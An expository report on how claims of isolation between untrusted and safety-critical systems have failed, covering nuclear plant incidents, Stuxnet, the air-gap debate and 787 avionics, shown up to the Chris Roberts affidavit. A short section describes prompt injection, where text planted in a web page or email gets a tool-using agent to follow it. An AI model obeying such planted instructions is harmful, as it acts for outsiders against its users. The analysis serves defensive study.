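# Historical failures of claimed isolation between untrusted and safety-critical systems

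## What an isolation claim says and how it can be false

An isolation claim is a statement that one computer system cannot affect another, or can affect it only in stated ways. Makers and operators of cars, aircraft, industrial plants and medical devices make such claims about the equipment that keeps people safe. Companies that run AI agents have recently begun to make them about their agents. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust, because they cannot see the wiring and software they would need to check them.

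In a car, for example, the dashboard entertainment unit plays music, pairs with phones and often has its own mobile connection. A separate small computer controls the brakes. Each exchanges messages with other components over a bus, a shared line that avoids the need for a wire between every pair of components. In cars this is usually a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. The maker might state that the entertainment unit and the brakes are on separate buses, so nobody who breaks into the entertainment unit can affect the brakes.

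The entertainment unit here is the untrusted system, meaning one that outsiders can reach or influence. The brakes are the safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure or misuse can injure people or cause serious damage. The boundary is whatever lies between them, such as empty space, a chip or a few lines of software. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, assumes that every entry point into a vehicle, including infotainment, could be vulnerable. On that assumption, the maker's claim depends entirely on the boundary, however well the entertainment unit is protected.

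Separate buses are standard advice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 32 carmakers, suppliers, security firms and experts for *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016). Of these, 22 wanted safety-critical and other systems on separate networks "to the extent possible", with limited communication between the two. Some of the 22 added that complete separation is often impractical because the two usually have to exchange a little data. For example, a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs speed data. Dave Wise said on GAO's podcast that separate networks "could limit the safety impacts" of an attack, which is a much weaker claim than "cannot touch the brakes".

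### What a single observation can settle

Engineers who build formal safety arguments use "claim" to mean a statement about a system that someone can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence (*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, 2010). A claim may be negative, for instance that a program does not contain certain weaknesses. Nearly all isolation claims are negative, which makes them easier to disprove than to prove by testing.

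Herley (2016) notes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one observed failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, since a failure may just not have happened yet. He distinguishes systems to which nothing bad *will* happen (set Y) from those to which nothing bad *can* happen (set K). Every system in K is also in Y, but a system can be in Y by luck.

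To say that a car's entertainment unit "cannot affect" its brakes is to say that nobody could make it do so. A researcher who makes the brakes respond to the unit in an empty car park has therefore refuted the claim, even if no criminal would ever have bothered. A manufacturer who replies that no customer has been harmed is defending a different claim, which the researcher did not dispute.

The same logic limits what the critics can claim. Herley mainly targeted advice of the form "without this defence you are not secure", which no observation can refute either. Showing that one barrier failed does not prove that every system needs a better one.

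### The barriers, and what would refute each

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it more exactly: the systems have no physical connection, and data crosses only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. A claim of an air gap is false if a working cable, modem or radio link connects the two systems. Carrying a disk between them doesn't make the claim false, because the definition allows transfer by hand.

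Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts, with devices that limit the traffic between them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual procedure for industrial plants, in which engineers map the data flows the plant needs and configure the devices between segments to allow only those. NIST also advises allowing connections only between neighbouring levels of the network, so that an office machine cannot talk directly to one that runs a pump. A single forbidden message that crosses between segments proves the isolation claim false. Newer US guidance relies less on segmentation. A document for industrial operators, posted in April 2026 by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), treats it as one layer of defence among several and assumes that a breach has already occurred.

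Components that share a bus may have no barrier between them, so isolation depends on which components share a bus. Tracing the entertainment unit and the brakes to the same bus would disprove a claim that they are on separate buses.

Where two buses have to exchange data, the maker fits a gateway, a component attached to both networks that decides which messages pass. But Shirey uses "gateway" for a component that merely enables two unlike networks to communicate, and keeps "guard" for one trusted to control what crosses. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "gateway" alone whether the part blocks anything. A claim that it does would be refuted if a message that should have been stopped got through, or if somebody on the untrusted side changed the gateway's software.

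A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. NIST treats it as an alternative to a firewall and notes that it may protect the machines below it from an intrusion on the network levels above. Its isolation claim is easier to state than most, and any data travelling the wrong way makes it false.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program runs. Shirey defines it as one that keeps potentially malicious software from every resource except those it is authorised to use. A claim that a program is sandboxed is therefore refuted if the program reads or changes any other resource, but not if it does damage with a resource it is authorised to use. In a looser sense, used by NIST, a sandbox is a test system on which engineers try out updates before installing them on live systems.

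Privilege separation means splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the authority to do harm. A claim of privilege separation is false if the exposed part does the harm anyway, or gets the privileged part to do it by sending a correctly formed request. Shirey's glossary gives the similar phrase "separation of privilege" a different meaning, dividing a task among several people or roles so that none can subvert it alone.

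### Three claims that sound alike

"The brakes are isolated from the entertainment unit" can mean at least three things:

- There is no connection between them.
- There is a connection, but something filters it.
- There is a connection, but nobody can do anything harmful through it.

People constantly confuse these, partly because the terms are ambiguous. TechTarget, a trade publisher, lists the "logical air gap" as a type of air gap in which two systems on the *same* network are kept apart by means such as encryption and access rules. That is not an air gap by Shirey's definition. An engineer may say "air-gapped" to describe systems separated by a filter, and a journalist or a minister will take it to mean that no wire connects them.

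The claims also differ in how far anyone can check them. A patient inspector with access to the machine can come close to confirming or refuting that a connection exists by examining the wiring and radios, but the finding can become outdated. NIST notes that safety systems in industrial plants were traditionally independent of the systems that run the process, but some designs now combine the two, which could let a sophisticated attacker reach both. A plant manager who says the safety system is independent may be describing the traditional design when the plant uses a combined one.

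A filter is harder to verify. Shirey says the difficulty with firewalls is deciding what to block, because the device must keep intruders out while letting authorised traffic through in both directions. An inspector can read the rules but must still trust that the device applies them and that no traffic bypasses it.

The claim that nothing harmful can pass is the hardest of the three to prove, because it depends on knowing everything the safety-critical system might do with every message it accepts. Testers can sample those behaviors but can rarely cover them all. The best support often comes from outside the computers. NIST gives the example of a mechanical relief valve, which keeps pressure within bounds whatever the digital controls are doing. A maker with such a valve has a much better argument than one with only a list of permitted messages.

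### Four ways of failing

Isolation claims have failed in four main ways, and some failures combine two or more of them.

An *undeclared connection* is a link that the claim left out, often because the person who made the claim did not know about it. For example, a contractor might install a modem for remote maintenance that nobody adds to the drawings.

An *alterable gateway* is one whose software an intruder can change from the untrusted side. For example, a chip between two buses might filter correctly until an intruder loads new software onto it.

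*Carried-in data* means files or updates that people bring across an air gap on laptops or removable media. For example, a technician might connect a laptop to the isolated system after using it on the office network that morning.

A *misused permitted channel* is a link allowed for one purpose that can also serve another. For example, a supplier's connection for reading temperatures might also accept new settings. This category also includes filters with rules that are too loose.

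These failures make different claims false. An undeclared connection disproves the claim that there is no connection, and it can also let traffic bypass a filter that works correctly. A gateway that can be altered defeats the claim that traffic is filtered. When data is carried across an air gap, the gap may be just as the operator described it, but the conclusion that nothing from outside can get in is false. When a permitted channel is misused, the wiring diagram and the filter's rules may both be accurate, and only the claim that the channel is harmless is false.

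Computer scientists of the 1970s would have recognized these failures. Shirey traces the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that sits between programs and everything they may access, to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. According to Shirey's glossary, an implementation must control every access, resist modification and be simple enough to verify. An undeclared connection violates the first condition, and a gateway that can be altered violates the second. Shirey wrote in 2007 that many of the problems the study called "current" still plagued information systems.

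### Grades of evidence

Evidence that a barrier has failed ranges from wrecked equipment to a remark at a conference. This report sorts it into five grades, listed from strongest to weakest. The grades are a working convention, not a published standard.

1. Harm or disruption in service: something went wrong in equipment that people were using.
2. Demonstration on an unmodified product: testers crossed the boundary in a car, pump or aircraft as its owner would have it.
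3. Laboratory result: they crossed it on a test bench, on parts taken out of the product, or with help that a real intruder would not have.
4. Analysis of software or documents: somebody read the code or the drawings and found a path, but did not travel it.
5. Allegation: somebody says that it happened or could happen, and has published nothing that others can check.

The grades measure how directly the evidence bears on real equipment, so an allegation ranks last however frightening it is. In early 2016, some people GAO interviewed pointed out that nobody had reported an attack on a vehicle's safety systems outside research. The best evidence about cars at that time was of the second grade, including the remote control of a Jeep Cherokee in July 2015.

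Harm in service does not by itself show which path caused it, and investigators may never publish the path. The grade of evidence needed to disprove a claim also depends on the claim. A wiring diagram is only analysis, but an accurate one that shows a cable disproves the claim that "there is no connection". It is weak evidence about whether anyone could do harm through the cable, and a test on the real product would be much stronger.

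### Agents that use tools

A tool-using agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives a request and descriptions of the tools it may use, then writes a call to one of them, for example to fetch a web page. Ordinary software, called the runtime, carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the task is done or the runtime reaches a limit.

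That added text is the weak point. A web page or an email comes from outsiders, and it enters the same stream as the user's instructions, as it did in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined. Somebody can therefore plant a sentence in a page that the agent follows as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The agent is in the same position as the car's entertainment unit, because outsiders can influence it through whatever it reads.

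Pirch and colleagues doubt that language models will become resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future. Written warnings to the model do not solve the problem, because later text can override them. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise want the system's structure, not prompts alone, to enforce its boundaries.

Operators use sandboxes and limited privileges because they assume that an agent may go wrong and want to restrict what it can then reach. In one of Pirch and colleagues' examples, a weather forecast tool should have no access to private email. They add that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once a tool can reach an unrestricted command line or an unfiltered channel. Even if a sandbox works as designed, an agent whose job includes reading a customer's files and sending email can send the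 wrong file to the wrong person without escaping.

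## Industrial plants: undeclared connections and the dispute over air gaps, 2003 to 2013

Factories, power stations and waterworks depend on control systems, the computers that open valves, drive pumps and show operators what is happening. Most sites also have an office network for email and business records. A typical isolation claim is that trouble on the office network cannot spread to the control systems. Some of the best-documented early tests of that claim come from American nuclear plants, because their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sometimes sends all of them a public notice about a failure at one.

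### The line behind the firewall at Davis-Besse

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Slammer Worm Dissection*. It existed only in a computer's memory, so switching the machine off removed it. It did harm by sending out so many copies of itself that they clogged the networks it was on.

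One of the networks Slammer reached was at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy. Plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to OODA Loop (2003), a news site that summarised the first public report of the incident. The NRC (2003) explained in an information notice that August that the firewall stood between FirstEnergy's corporate network and the outside world, and that its rules blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. The plant's network was linked to the corporate one, so the firewall should have protected both.

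But a consultant who supplied some of FirstEnergy's software had a T1 line, a dedicated high-speed connection, that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, then spread over the T1 line to the corporate network and from there to the plant.

Computers at the site slowed down during the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a panel that shows the plant's most important readings in one place. It stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that the display panel had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect. The reactor had been offline since early 2002, when workers found a hole of about 6 by 5 inches in the reactor head.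 The NRC wrote that the losses burdened the operators but that the plant's control and protection functions were unaffected.

The T1 line was an undeclared connection in the sense used in the previous section, but the consultant knew about it, and presumably so did whoever at FirstEnergy arranged it. The NRC had warned plants about this problem in a security order of February 2002, eleven months before the worm. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order and did not pass it on to the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. Those engineers also had not heard about Microsoft's fix for the flaw, which had been available since July 2002.

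Afterwards FirstEnergy began to document every external connection, installed the fix, and put a firewall between the corporate network and the plant network. The new firewall suggests that nothing had filtered traffic between the two networks before, and that the plant had relied on a barrier at the outer edge of the corporate network.

### Did the worm reach anything that mattered?

The incident refutes the staff's belief that the firewall protected the plant network, and the evidence is of the strongest grade because equipment in service stopped working. The NRC was defending a different claim, about safety-related systems. It pointed out in a press release that its rules require these systems to be isolated from others or to have "send-only communication" with them, and added that neither of the lost systems affected the safe operation of a plant (NRC, 2003). On that view, the isolation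 of safety-related systems had held.

Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, was not satisfied and wrote to the NRC's chairman (Markey, 2003). He asked whether regulators had introduced the display panel because monitoring equipment failed in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and why plants run such systems if they do not affect safety. Matthew Chiramal of the NRC had already partly answered this in *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*, telling CBS News that operators use the two systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but that the systems do not formally count as safety equipment.

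The NRC and Markey agreed about what had failed but disagreed about what counted as "safety". The NRC's definition is defensible, because a reactor's automatic protection does not depend on the panel. It is also convenient, because it excludes equipment that people would look at first in an emergency. Markey made a better point when the NRC told him that the reactor was "in a safely defueled condition". He replied that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants", and asked whether operators could have shut down the infected server, which was the remedy, with the reactor at full power. The incident does not settle that question, because the reactor held no fuel. It shows that the worm did not get into the protection systems on one day in January, but very little about how well the operators would have coped without their screens.

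FirstEnergy had broken no rule. Chris Wysopal, of the security firm AtStake, told CBS News that in that case the rules "must be totally wrong". The NRC did not publish its notice until seven months after the worm. Chiramal said the agency had learned of the incident "through the grapevine", although Poulsen reported that a FirstEnergy official had emailed the NRC in April. If news of a failure at a regulated nuclear plant took that long to come out, similar failures at chemical works and water companies may well have never become public.

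### Browns Ferry and Hatch: no attacker needed

On 19 August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, shut down the Unit 3 reactor by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. These pumps push water through the core, and without them the reactor was at high power with low flow, a condition in which it can become unstable. The NRC (2007) described the cause in another information notice. The controllers that set the pumps' speed shared an Ethernet network with a lot of other plant equipment. Some messages on such a network go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. Too much traffic can make a device fall behind or freeze. The pump controllers froze, and when staff tested them later, they failed at traffic levels that the plant's network could easily carry.

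A controller on a water-treatment unit failed at the same moment. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant, could not establish whether this controller had flooded the network with traffic or had failed because of the flood. Information from the controller's vendor suggested that the flood had caused the failure, but the vendor had an interest in that explanation.

The Register (2007) quoted TVA spokesman Terry Johnson as saying that the control network "is not connected to the network outside the plant", though it did connect a very large number of devices inside. Two members of Congress, Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, argued that until somebody explained the traffic, neither TVA nor the NRC could know that it had not come from outside, according to *"Data storm" blamed for nuclear-plant shutdown*, a news report on the website of the group TMIA.

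The NRC (2007) conceded in its reply to them that it had never conclusively determined the source, but it was confident that there had been no attack because the control network was "physically and electrically independent" of any network that reached outside the plant. That argument is uncomfortable after Davis-Besse, where the staff had also trusted a barrier between themselves and the internet, and a claim of isolation cannot be the main evidence that isolation held. However, the NRC and TVA had also specifically considered an outside source and ruled it out, because nobody could reach the controllers remotely and because of the way the parts had failed. The NRC is probably right, and nothing published about Browns Ferry refutes TVA's claim.

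The incident did expose a dependence inside the boundary. Two pumps that were supposed to back each other up shared a network, and one burst of traffic disabled both. TVA unplugged the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor and, as a longer-term fix, put firewalls in front of the vulnerable devices. The plant's safety systems worked as designed throughout. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* of the incident reports two days offline and an estimated $600,000 in lost revenue.

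*Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that a software update on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia led to an emergency shutdown of Unit 2 that lasted 48 hours. An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, installed the update on 7 March 2008 on a computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was designed to keep the data on the two systems the same. When the office computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well, according to the plant's report to the NRC, which Krebs cited.

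The Hatch incident resembles a misused permitted channel, except that nobody misused it. The link was there so that an office computer could read plant data, but it also let that computer change the data. Anyone who had described the link as being for monitoring only would have been wrong, and no wiring diagram would have revealed the error, because the cable was where it was supposed to be. Hatch refutes an isolation claim only if somebody at the plant had made one. Otherwise, it shows an unnoticed dependence. The reactor failed in the safe direction, by stopping.

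An engineer can arguably learn more from these two cases than from Davis-Besse, because a clumsy update can disprove an isolation claim as well as a skilled intruder can. The cases are easy to label "cyber incidents" and forget because no attacker was involved.

### Stuxnet and data carried by hand

Stuxnet, a worm built to interfere with industrial equipment, came to light in July 2010. The most useful early official account is *Statement for the Record* (McGurk, 2010), given to a Senate committee by Seán McGurk, who ran the national cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He said Stuxnet was the first worm written specifically to target control systems with a particular combination of hardware and software. It searched for one manufacturer's equipment and then for particular features in the program that equipment was running. It changed the program only if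 it found those features, and it hid the change from the operators, whose screens would continue to show normal operation.

McGurk concluded from this selectivity that whoever wrote it probably had one specific industrial process in mind, but in November 2010 his department did not know which one. His statement reports no damage to any plant.

Stuxnet's target is now generally said to be Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where centrifuges separate one kind of uranium from another. In the usual telling, an air gap protected the plant's control systems, and somebody carried the worm across it on a USB drive. The novelist Larry Constantine, commenting on the website of the Canadian control-security specialist Eric Byres, wrote that Natanz had had an air gap and added, "So much for that." Byres himself treated it as common knowledge that Stuxnet spread on USB drives.

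If the story is right, Natanz is a clear example of harmful data being carried across an air gap. The air gap may have been as complete as its owners believed, and the only error may have been to conclude that nothing harmful could get in.

The evidence about Stuxnet is uneven, though. DHS analyzed the code with help from Idaho National Laboratory, so what the worm could do to a controller is well established. That analysis does not show how it entered any particular building. Outsiders know the layout of the Natanz network mainly at second hand. Figures for the number of centrifuges wrecked are estimates by outside analysts, and are less certain than the outage times at Davis-Besse, which a regulator published to the minute.

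A less dramatic case is better documented. McGurk (2011), in a second *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that early in 2010 an employee of an American company went to an industry event and copied the presentation slides from the instructor's flash drive to a company laptop. Unknown to the organisers, the drive carried malicious software called Mariposa. When the employee used the laptop back at work, the infection quickly spread to nearly 100 systems. DHS sent a team for two days to help find the infected machines. McGurk did not say that the company had an air gap or that any machinery misbehaved, so the case does not refute a claim of isolation. It does show that a flash drive can bring malware into a company when the people using it are only doing their jobs.

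Stuxnet changed what people thought was at stake. Slammer had blinded operators by accident, whereas Stuxnet could give a machine new orders and lie to the operators about it. (Malware aimed at the separate controllers that shut a plant down in an emergency came later.)

### Eleven connections on average

On 25 May 2011 McGurk testified again, this time to a subcommittee on national security. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), he said that his department had carried out hundreds of vulnerability assessments in the private sector and that "in no case" had it found the operations network separated from the company's business network. He said there were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in some extreme cases. These figures became the most quoted statistics in the debate, usually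 without any context.

He gave the figures in passing, at the end of an answer about how to protect old equipment. He did not define "direct connection", name an industry or provide a table.

At the same hearing, McGurk was asked what share of companies his DHS teams could reach. He said that they had done 75 risk assessments over the past year and had never had to turn anyone away. He described the process as "completely voluntary", and the request had to come from industry. In his Senate statement six months earlier, he said that the programme had made more than 50 onsite assessments in fiscal year 2010, across 15 states and two territories, and that some were in remote places where a single control system was a potential point of failure for the whole community.

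So the sample consists of companies that asked for help, and it is hard to say how that skews the result. A company that asks the government to inspect its network probably worries about security more than most, so its systems might be better separated than average. But a company that has fully isolated its systems might see no reason to ask, while one that has just suffered a break-in has a strong reason. Military sites are outside the private sector, and a small number of very dangerous plants could have real air gaps without appearing in a sample like this one.

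Even so, if separated networks were common, selection would have to be very strong to produce zero out of hundreds. It is reasonable to conclude that they were rare in American industry in 2011, but not that all control systems are connected.

The average of 11 connections per site may be far higher than the number at a typical plant, because a few heavily connected sites could raise it. In a hypothetical group of 200 sites with 2,200 connections in total, five sites with 250 each would account for 1,250, leaving the other 195 with about five apiece. Even so, a single connection is enough to refute a claim that a plant has none.

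McGurk also did not say what the companies had believed before the teams arrived. Some must have known that their networks were connected, and had perhaps put a firewall on every link. His finding does not show that those companies were wrong about anything. His figures are counts of connections, but people tend to quote them as counts of false claims of isolation.

### Are air gaps a myth?

Byres seized on the testimony. In a blog post that he later updated, Byres (2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, argued that real air gaps do not exist in industrial control and that believing in them is dangerous. (ICS and SCADA are the trade's abbreviations for industrial control systems.)

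Byres argues that a plant can create an air gap by unplugging its cable to the office, but will soon need to bring in files from outside. An engineering consultant sends new control logic to correct a design flaw, a software company issues an urgent security fix, or the laboratory has a better recipe for the product. None of these can be put off forever, so somebody loads the files onto a USB drive or a laptop, or installs a modem. Byres thinks these routes are just as easy to infect as a network cable and harder to manage, and the plant can't monitor them as it could the cable.

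Byres had some support from manufacturers. Siemens had advised customers in one security notice to isolate their equipment with an air gap, but removed the advice a few months later, and one of its directors said publicly people should forget the "myth of the air gap". Chris Blask, who ran a security company, went further than Byres in the comments, arguing that the belief in isolation was more dangerous than any technical flaw because a company that thinks it is immune will not look for intruders and will have no plan for dealing with them.

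Byres had a commercial interest in the dispute, since plant managers who gave up on air gaps were likely customers for his company's products. He was chief executive of Byres Security when IT World Canada interviewed him about Browns Ferry, on which he had been a consultant. His posts appeared on the website of Tofino Security, which sold products for dividing control networks into protected zones. Tofino's profile of the Browns Ferry shutdown has a passage headed "Why Tofino would have helped". This interest doesn't make him wrong, and his best evidence came from McGurk, who had nothing to sell. But most of the published replies to Byres are comments on his own company's website, where his strongest opponents are unlikely to be found.

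In 2008, Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro wrote that critical control systems should never connect to the internet. After Byres quoted him as a believer in air gaps, Ferguson wrote to say that he had changed his mind. Byres reported the change with some delight in *SCADA Security*, quoting a newer paper in which Ferguson called physical separation unfeasible in the real world. But Ferguson's comment under the original post was much more qualified. He still thought that an air gap removes "a vast amount of the threat", and although he understood why many businesses cannot or will not have one, he wrote that "saying it cannot be done is disingenuous".

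Another commenter called the argument a straw man. He wrote that air-gapped networks are expensive, so organisations keep them for their most sensitive systems and let very few people near them, and that most security professionals will never see one. If that is true, it also weakens the argument from McGurk's figures, because the sites with real gaps are the least likely to invite visitors. Byres partly agreed, accepting that trivial devices such as his home thermostat have true air gaps and saying he had been "led to believe" that reactor controls in nuclear plants might too.

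A defender of air gaps can also argue that the famous failures happened because an air gap was missing or poorly maintained. Davis-Besse had a firewall that a forgotten connection bypassed, and Hatch had a working link between its office and control systems. On this view, neither case counts against air gaps, because neither plant had one. Better rules about USB drives might also have kept the worm out of Natanz.

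The first part of this reply is correct. The second is risky, because if every air gap that fails is said to have been badly kept, no failure can count against air gaps, and the advice becomes the kind that Herley complained about. Byres's opposing position has the same weakness. He insists that all control systems are connected to the outside world "in some fashion", and he counts a USB drive as a connection. By that standard, any machine that has ever received an update is connected, so his claim cannot be refuted.

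Much of the dispute was about definitions, as Byres acknowledged when readers accused him of attacking one-way links, the hardware that lets data out of a plant but not in. In a later post, *SCADA Air Gaps*, he wrote that he had no objection to the technology and was criticising the "philosophy" that a control system can be truly isolated. He argued that complete isolation is a single defence, so one mistake defeats it. Few of his critics disagreed with that argument. One of them compared an air gap to an arrow in a quiver, useful as long as you bring others.

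Byres had the better case on the narrower question. The inference "we have an air gap, so nothing can get in" fails even when a plant has no network connection, and McGurk's assessments suggest that most American plants had no air gap to begin with. But Byres never showed that cutting the connection makes a plant less safe than filtering it. That would require comparing infections at plants with and without a network link, and he offered examples instead. His claim that belief in air gaps itself does harm is plausible but also has little evidence behind it. At Davis-Besse the staff trusted the firewall and missed the software fix, but the NRC wrote only that the engineers were unaware of the fix, without linking this to their trust in the firewall.

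One engineer described an old control system that he had thought was a fairly good example of a working air gap, until he reconsidered. Its two PCs were on their own network, with no link to any other. Staff made backups onto new blank CDs and never brought in used ones, and the operating system could not use the PCs' USB ports. But a serial cable that collected operating data for the site's records bypassed the PCs and ran straight to the controllers, and somebody had attached its other end to the corporate network for convenience. The engineer concluded that the PCs might have had a reasonable air gap, but the equipment they controlled had none.

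## Aircraft: passenger networks and flight systems, 2007 to 2026

Boeing planned to connect the 787's passenger network to networks that the aircraft needs for safe flight. It submitted the design to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an airliner before the maker can sell it. Boeing and the FAA therefore both knew about the connection years before the aircraft carried any passengers, whereas the connection at Davis-Besse was discovered after a worm had used it.

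When a new feature falls outside the FAA's ordinary rules, the agency writes a special condition, a rule for one aircraft design. It proposed one for the 787 in April 2007. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explained that the design allowed "new kinds of passenger connectivity to previously isolated data networks". The FAA's existing rules and safety assessments did not account for people breaking into an aircraft's data buses.

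The FAA sorted the 787's systems into three groups, known as domains. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) gives a fuller account of what each one usually contains:

- The aircraft control domain has the flight controls, navigation and everything else whose main job is to keep the aircraft flying safely.
- The airline information domain serves the crew and the mechanics. It includes maintenance systems and electronic flight bags, the devices that have replaced pilots' paper charts and manuals. It also carries data between the other two domains.
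- The passenger information and entertainment domain has the films, the moving map and the internet connection.

The FAA's condition required Boeing's design to prevent "all inadvertent or malicious changes to, and all adverse impacts upon" anything in the first two domains from any point in the third. In Herley's terms, the FAA wanted assurance that nothing bad *can* happen to the aircraft from the cabin. Testing alone cannot establish that, although engineers have since mathematically proved narrower properties of this kind for some flight software.

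### What the pilots and Airbus objected to

The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the crew to have a backup means of cutting off passengers' access. The FAA replied in its final *Special Conditions* (2008) that Boeing could provide one, but that the agency preferred not to dictate specific features. The aircraft might instead cut passengers off automatically, for example.

Airbus, Boeing's main rival, had an interest in keeping the conditions manageable because it could expect to face similar ones, as it later did with the A350, but it was right about the central problem. It argued that "shall prevent all" left no allowance for any weakness, and that no maker could demonstrate this over an aircraft's whole life because threats change too fast. Airbus said the only way to comply would be to separate the passenger domain physically, without even a shared satellite link, which it considered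 unworkable because some communication is always necessary. It proposed that makers should identify the threats, assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

The FAA agreed with Airbus's reading but kept the wording, replying that technology existed for sharing resources without letting unauthorised people do harm. Elsewhere in the same document, however, it wrote that Boeing had to reduce vulnerabilities "to an appropriate level of assurance", depending on the risk, which is a much weaker standard than complete prevention. Only the detailed compliance criteria that the FAA developed for the 787 could reconcile the two, and the FAA mentioned these without printing them. It was evidently satisfied, since it certified the aircraft in 2011, but the public record does not show which standard Boeing met.

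The FAA was more flexible about access from outside the aircraft, for example by satellite or through an airline's maintenance network, than about access from the cabin. It published a separate condition on outside access five days before the one on passengers (FAA, 2007). Airbus objected to both in nearly the same words, but for outside access the FAA adopted several parts of Airbus's proposed text. Boeing had to identify threats, assess them and put protections in place, and the FAA acknowledged that some remaining vulnerabilities might need to be judged case by case. There is a reasonable argument for being stricter about the cabin, since an aircraft has to communicate with the ground but does not need anything from its passengers' screens.

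Airbus also noted that the passenger condition did not protect the aircraft control domain from the airline information domain, which might contain portable flight bags. The FAA replied that other rules covered this. Later developments strengthened the objection. By 2020, according to GAO, suppliers were developing flight bags that could send instructions directly to an aircraft's flight management system in the air, and malicious software on such a device could spread to the systems connected to it. An intruder in the cabin might therefore try to enter the airline information domain first and reach the flight systems from there.

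### What separates the cabin from the cockpit

The 787's passenger network has a link to the rest of the aircraft, which the regulator described in the special conditions based on the maker's own design. Whether anyone could do harm through that link depends on the barrier between them.

GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, published on 14 April 2015, described the barrier between cabin and cockpit systems as a firewall. Four of the 15 aviation and cybersecurity experts GAO consulted discussed firewalls, and all four pointed out that people can hack a firewall like any other software. They said that somebody in the cabin could get past the firewall to the avionics, the electronics that pilots use to fly and navigate, if the cabin and cockpit systems shared wiring or a router and used the same networking technology as the internet. The experts also thought that internet access in the cabin should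 count as a direct link between the aircraft and the outside world. A passenger's laptop might pick up malicious software from a website without the passenger knowing.

The warning applies only if the systems are connected in a particular way, and GAO did not test whether any aircraft connected them that way. It is expert opinion about a type of design, which is weaker evidence than an analysis of a particular aircraft's drawings or code.

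GAO's 2020 report is more reassuring. Flight control functions need no input from the cabin, so manufacturers isolate them from anything the cabin transmits. A one-way link carries flight data to passengers' screens so they can see where they are. Other protections are physical, such as a switch in the landing gear that prevents anyone from loading new software into the avionics unless the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

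As the first section explained, a claim about a one-way link is easier to check than a claim about a firewall, so it matters which one an aircraft has. The two reports do not establish which it is. In 2020, GAO listed both one-way buses and firewalls among the protections and noted that designs vary widely. Many older aircraft use a 1977 data bus standard that was originally designed to be one-way. A newer standard, from 2005, lets data travel both ways, and airlines like it because mechanics can quickly get information about an aircraft's condition.

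Journalists have sometimes described these arrangements as simpler and stricter than they are. Smithsonian Magazine wrote that under industry standards and FAA regulation the three domains "must not share data pathways". Its next paragraph quoted an executive at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace on how the industry makes such pathways one-way, which means that the domains do share them. The FAA's answer to Airbus had explicitly allowed domains to share resources, provided that nothing harmful passed between them.

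### Chris Roberts and the sideways aircraft

On 15 April 2015, the day after GAO published its first report, a security consultant, Chris Roberts, was on a United Airlines flight when he joked on Twitter about hacking the plane's entertainment system and oxygen masks. FBI agents met him when he landed in Syracuse, New York, and seized his computers. A month later Jorge Barrera, of the Canadian broadcaster APTN, obtained the affidavit the FBI had used to get a search warrant.

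Roberts had already talked to the FBI that February and March. According to the affidavit, he told agents that he had broken into entertainment systems in flight 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014, on Boeing and Airbus aircraft. On one of those flights, he supposedly also reached the computer that manages engine thrust and commanded one engine to climb, making the aircraft move sideways.

If that happened, it would be the only known case of a passenger affecting an aircraft's flight through its entertainment system. But the affidavit is only an FBI agent's account of what Roberts said. UPI (2015) noted that the agent, Mike Hurley, did not specify the flight, date or aircraft type, so nobody can look for a matching flight recording or a pilot who remembers it.

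Roberts neither confirmed the story nor clearly denied it. He told *Wired* that the agents had picked "one paragraph out of a lot of discussions" and that context was missing, but Techdirt's *FBI Investigating Chris Roberts For Hacking Flight WiFi, Taking Control Of Engines* (2015) noted that this was not a denial. He had earlier described taking over flight controls only in simulated flights, according to Science Times' *Hacker's Claims of Commandeering a Commercial Flight Dismissed by Industry Experts* (2015). An agent could have mistaken a simulation for a real flight, or Roberts could have exaggerated, as some people in his own profession suspected (Fortune, 2015).

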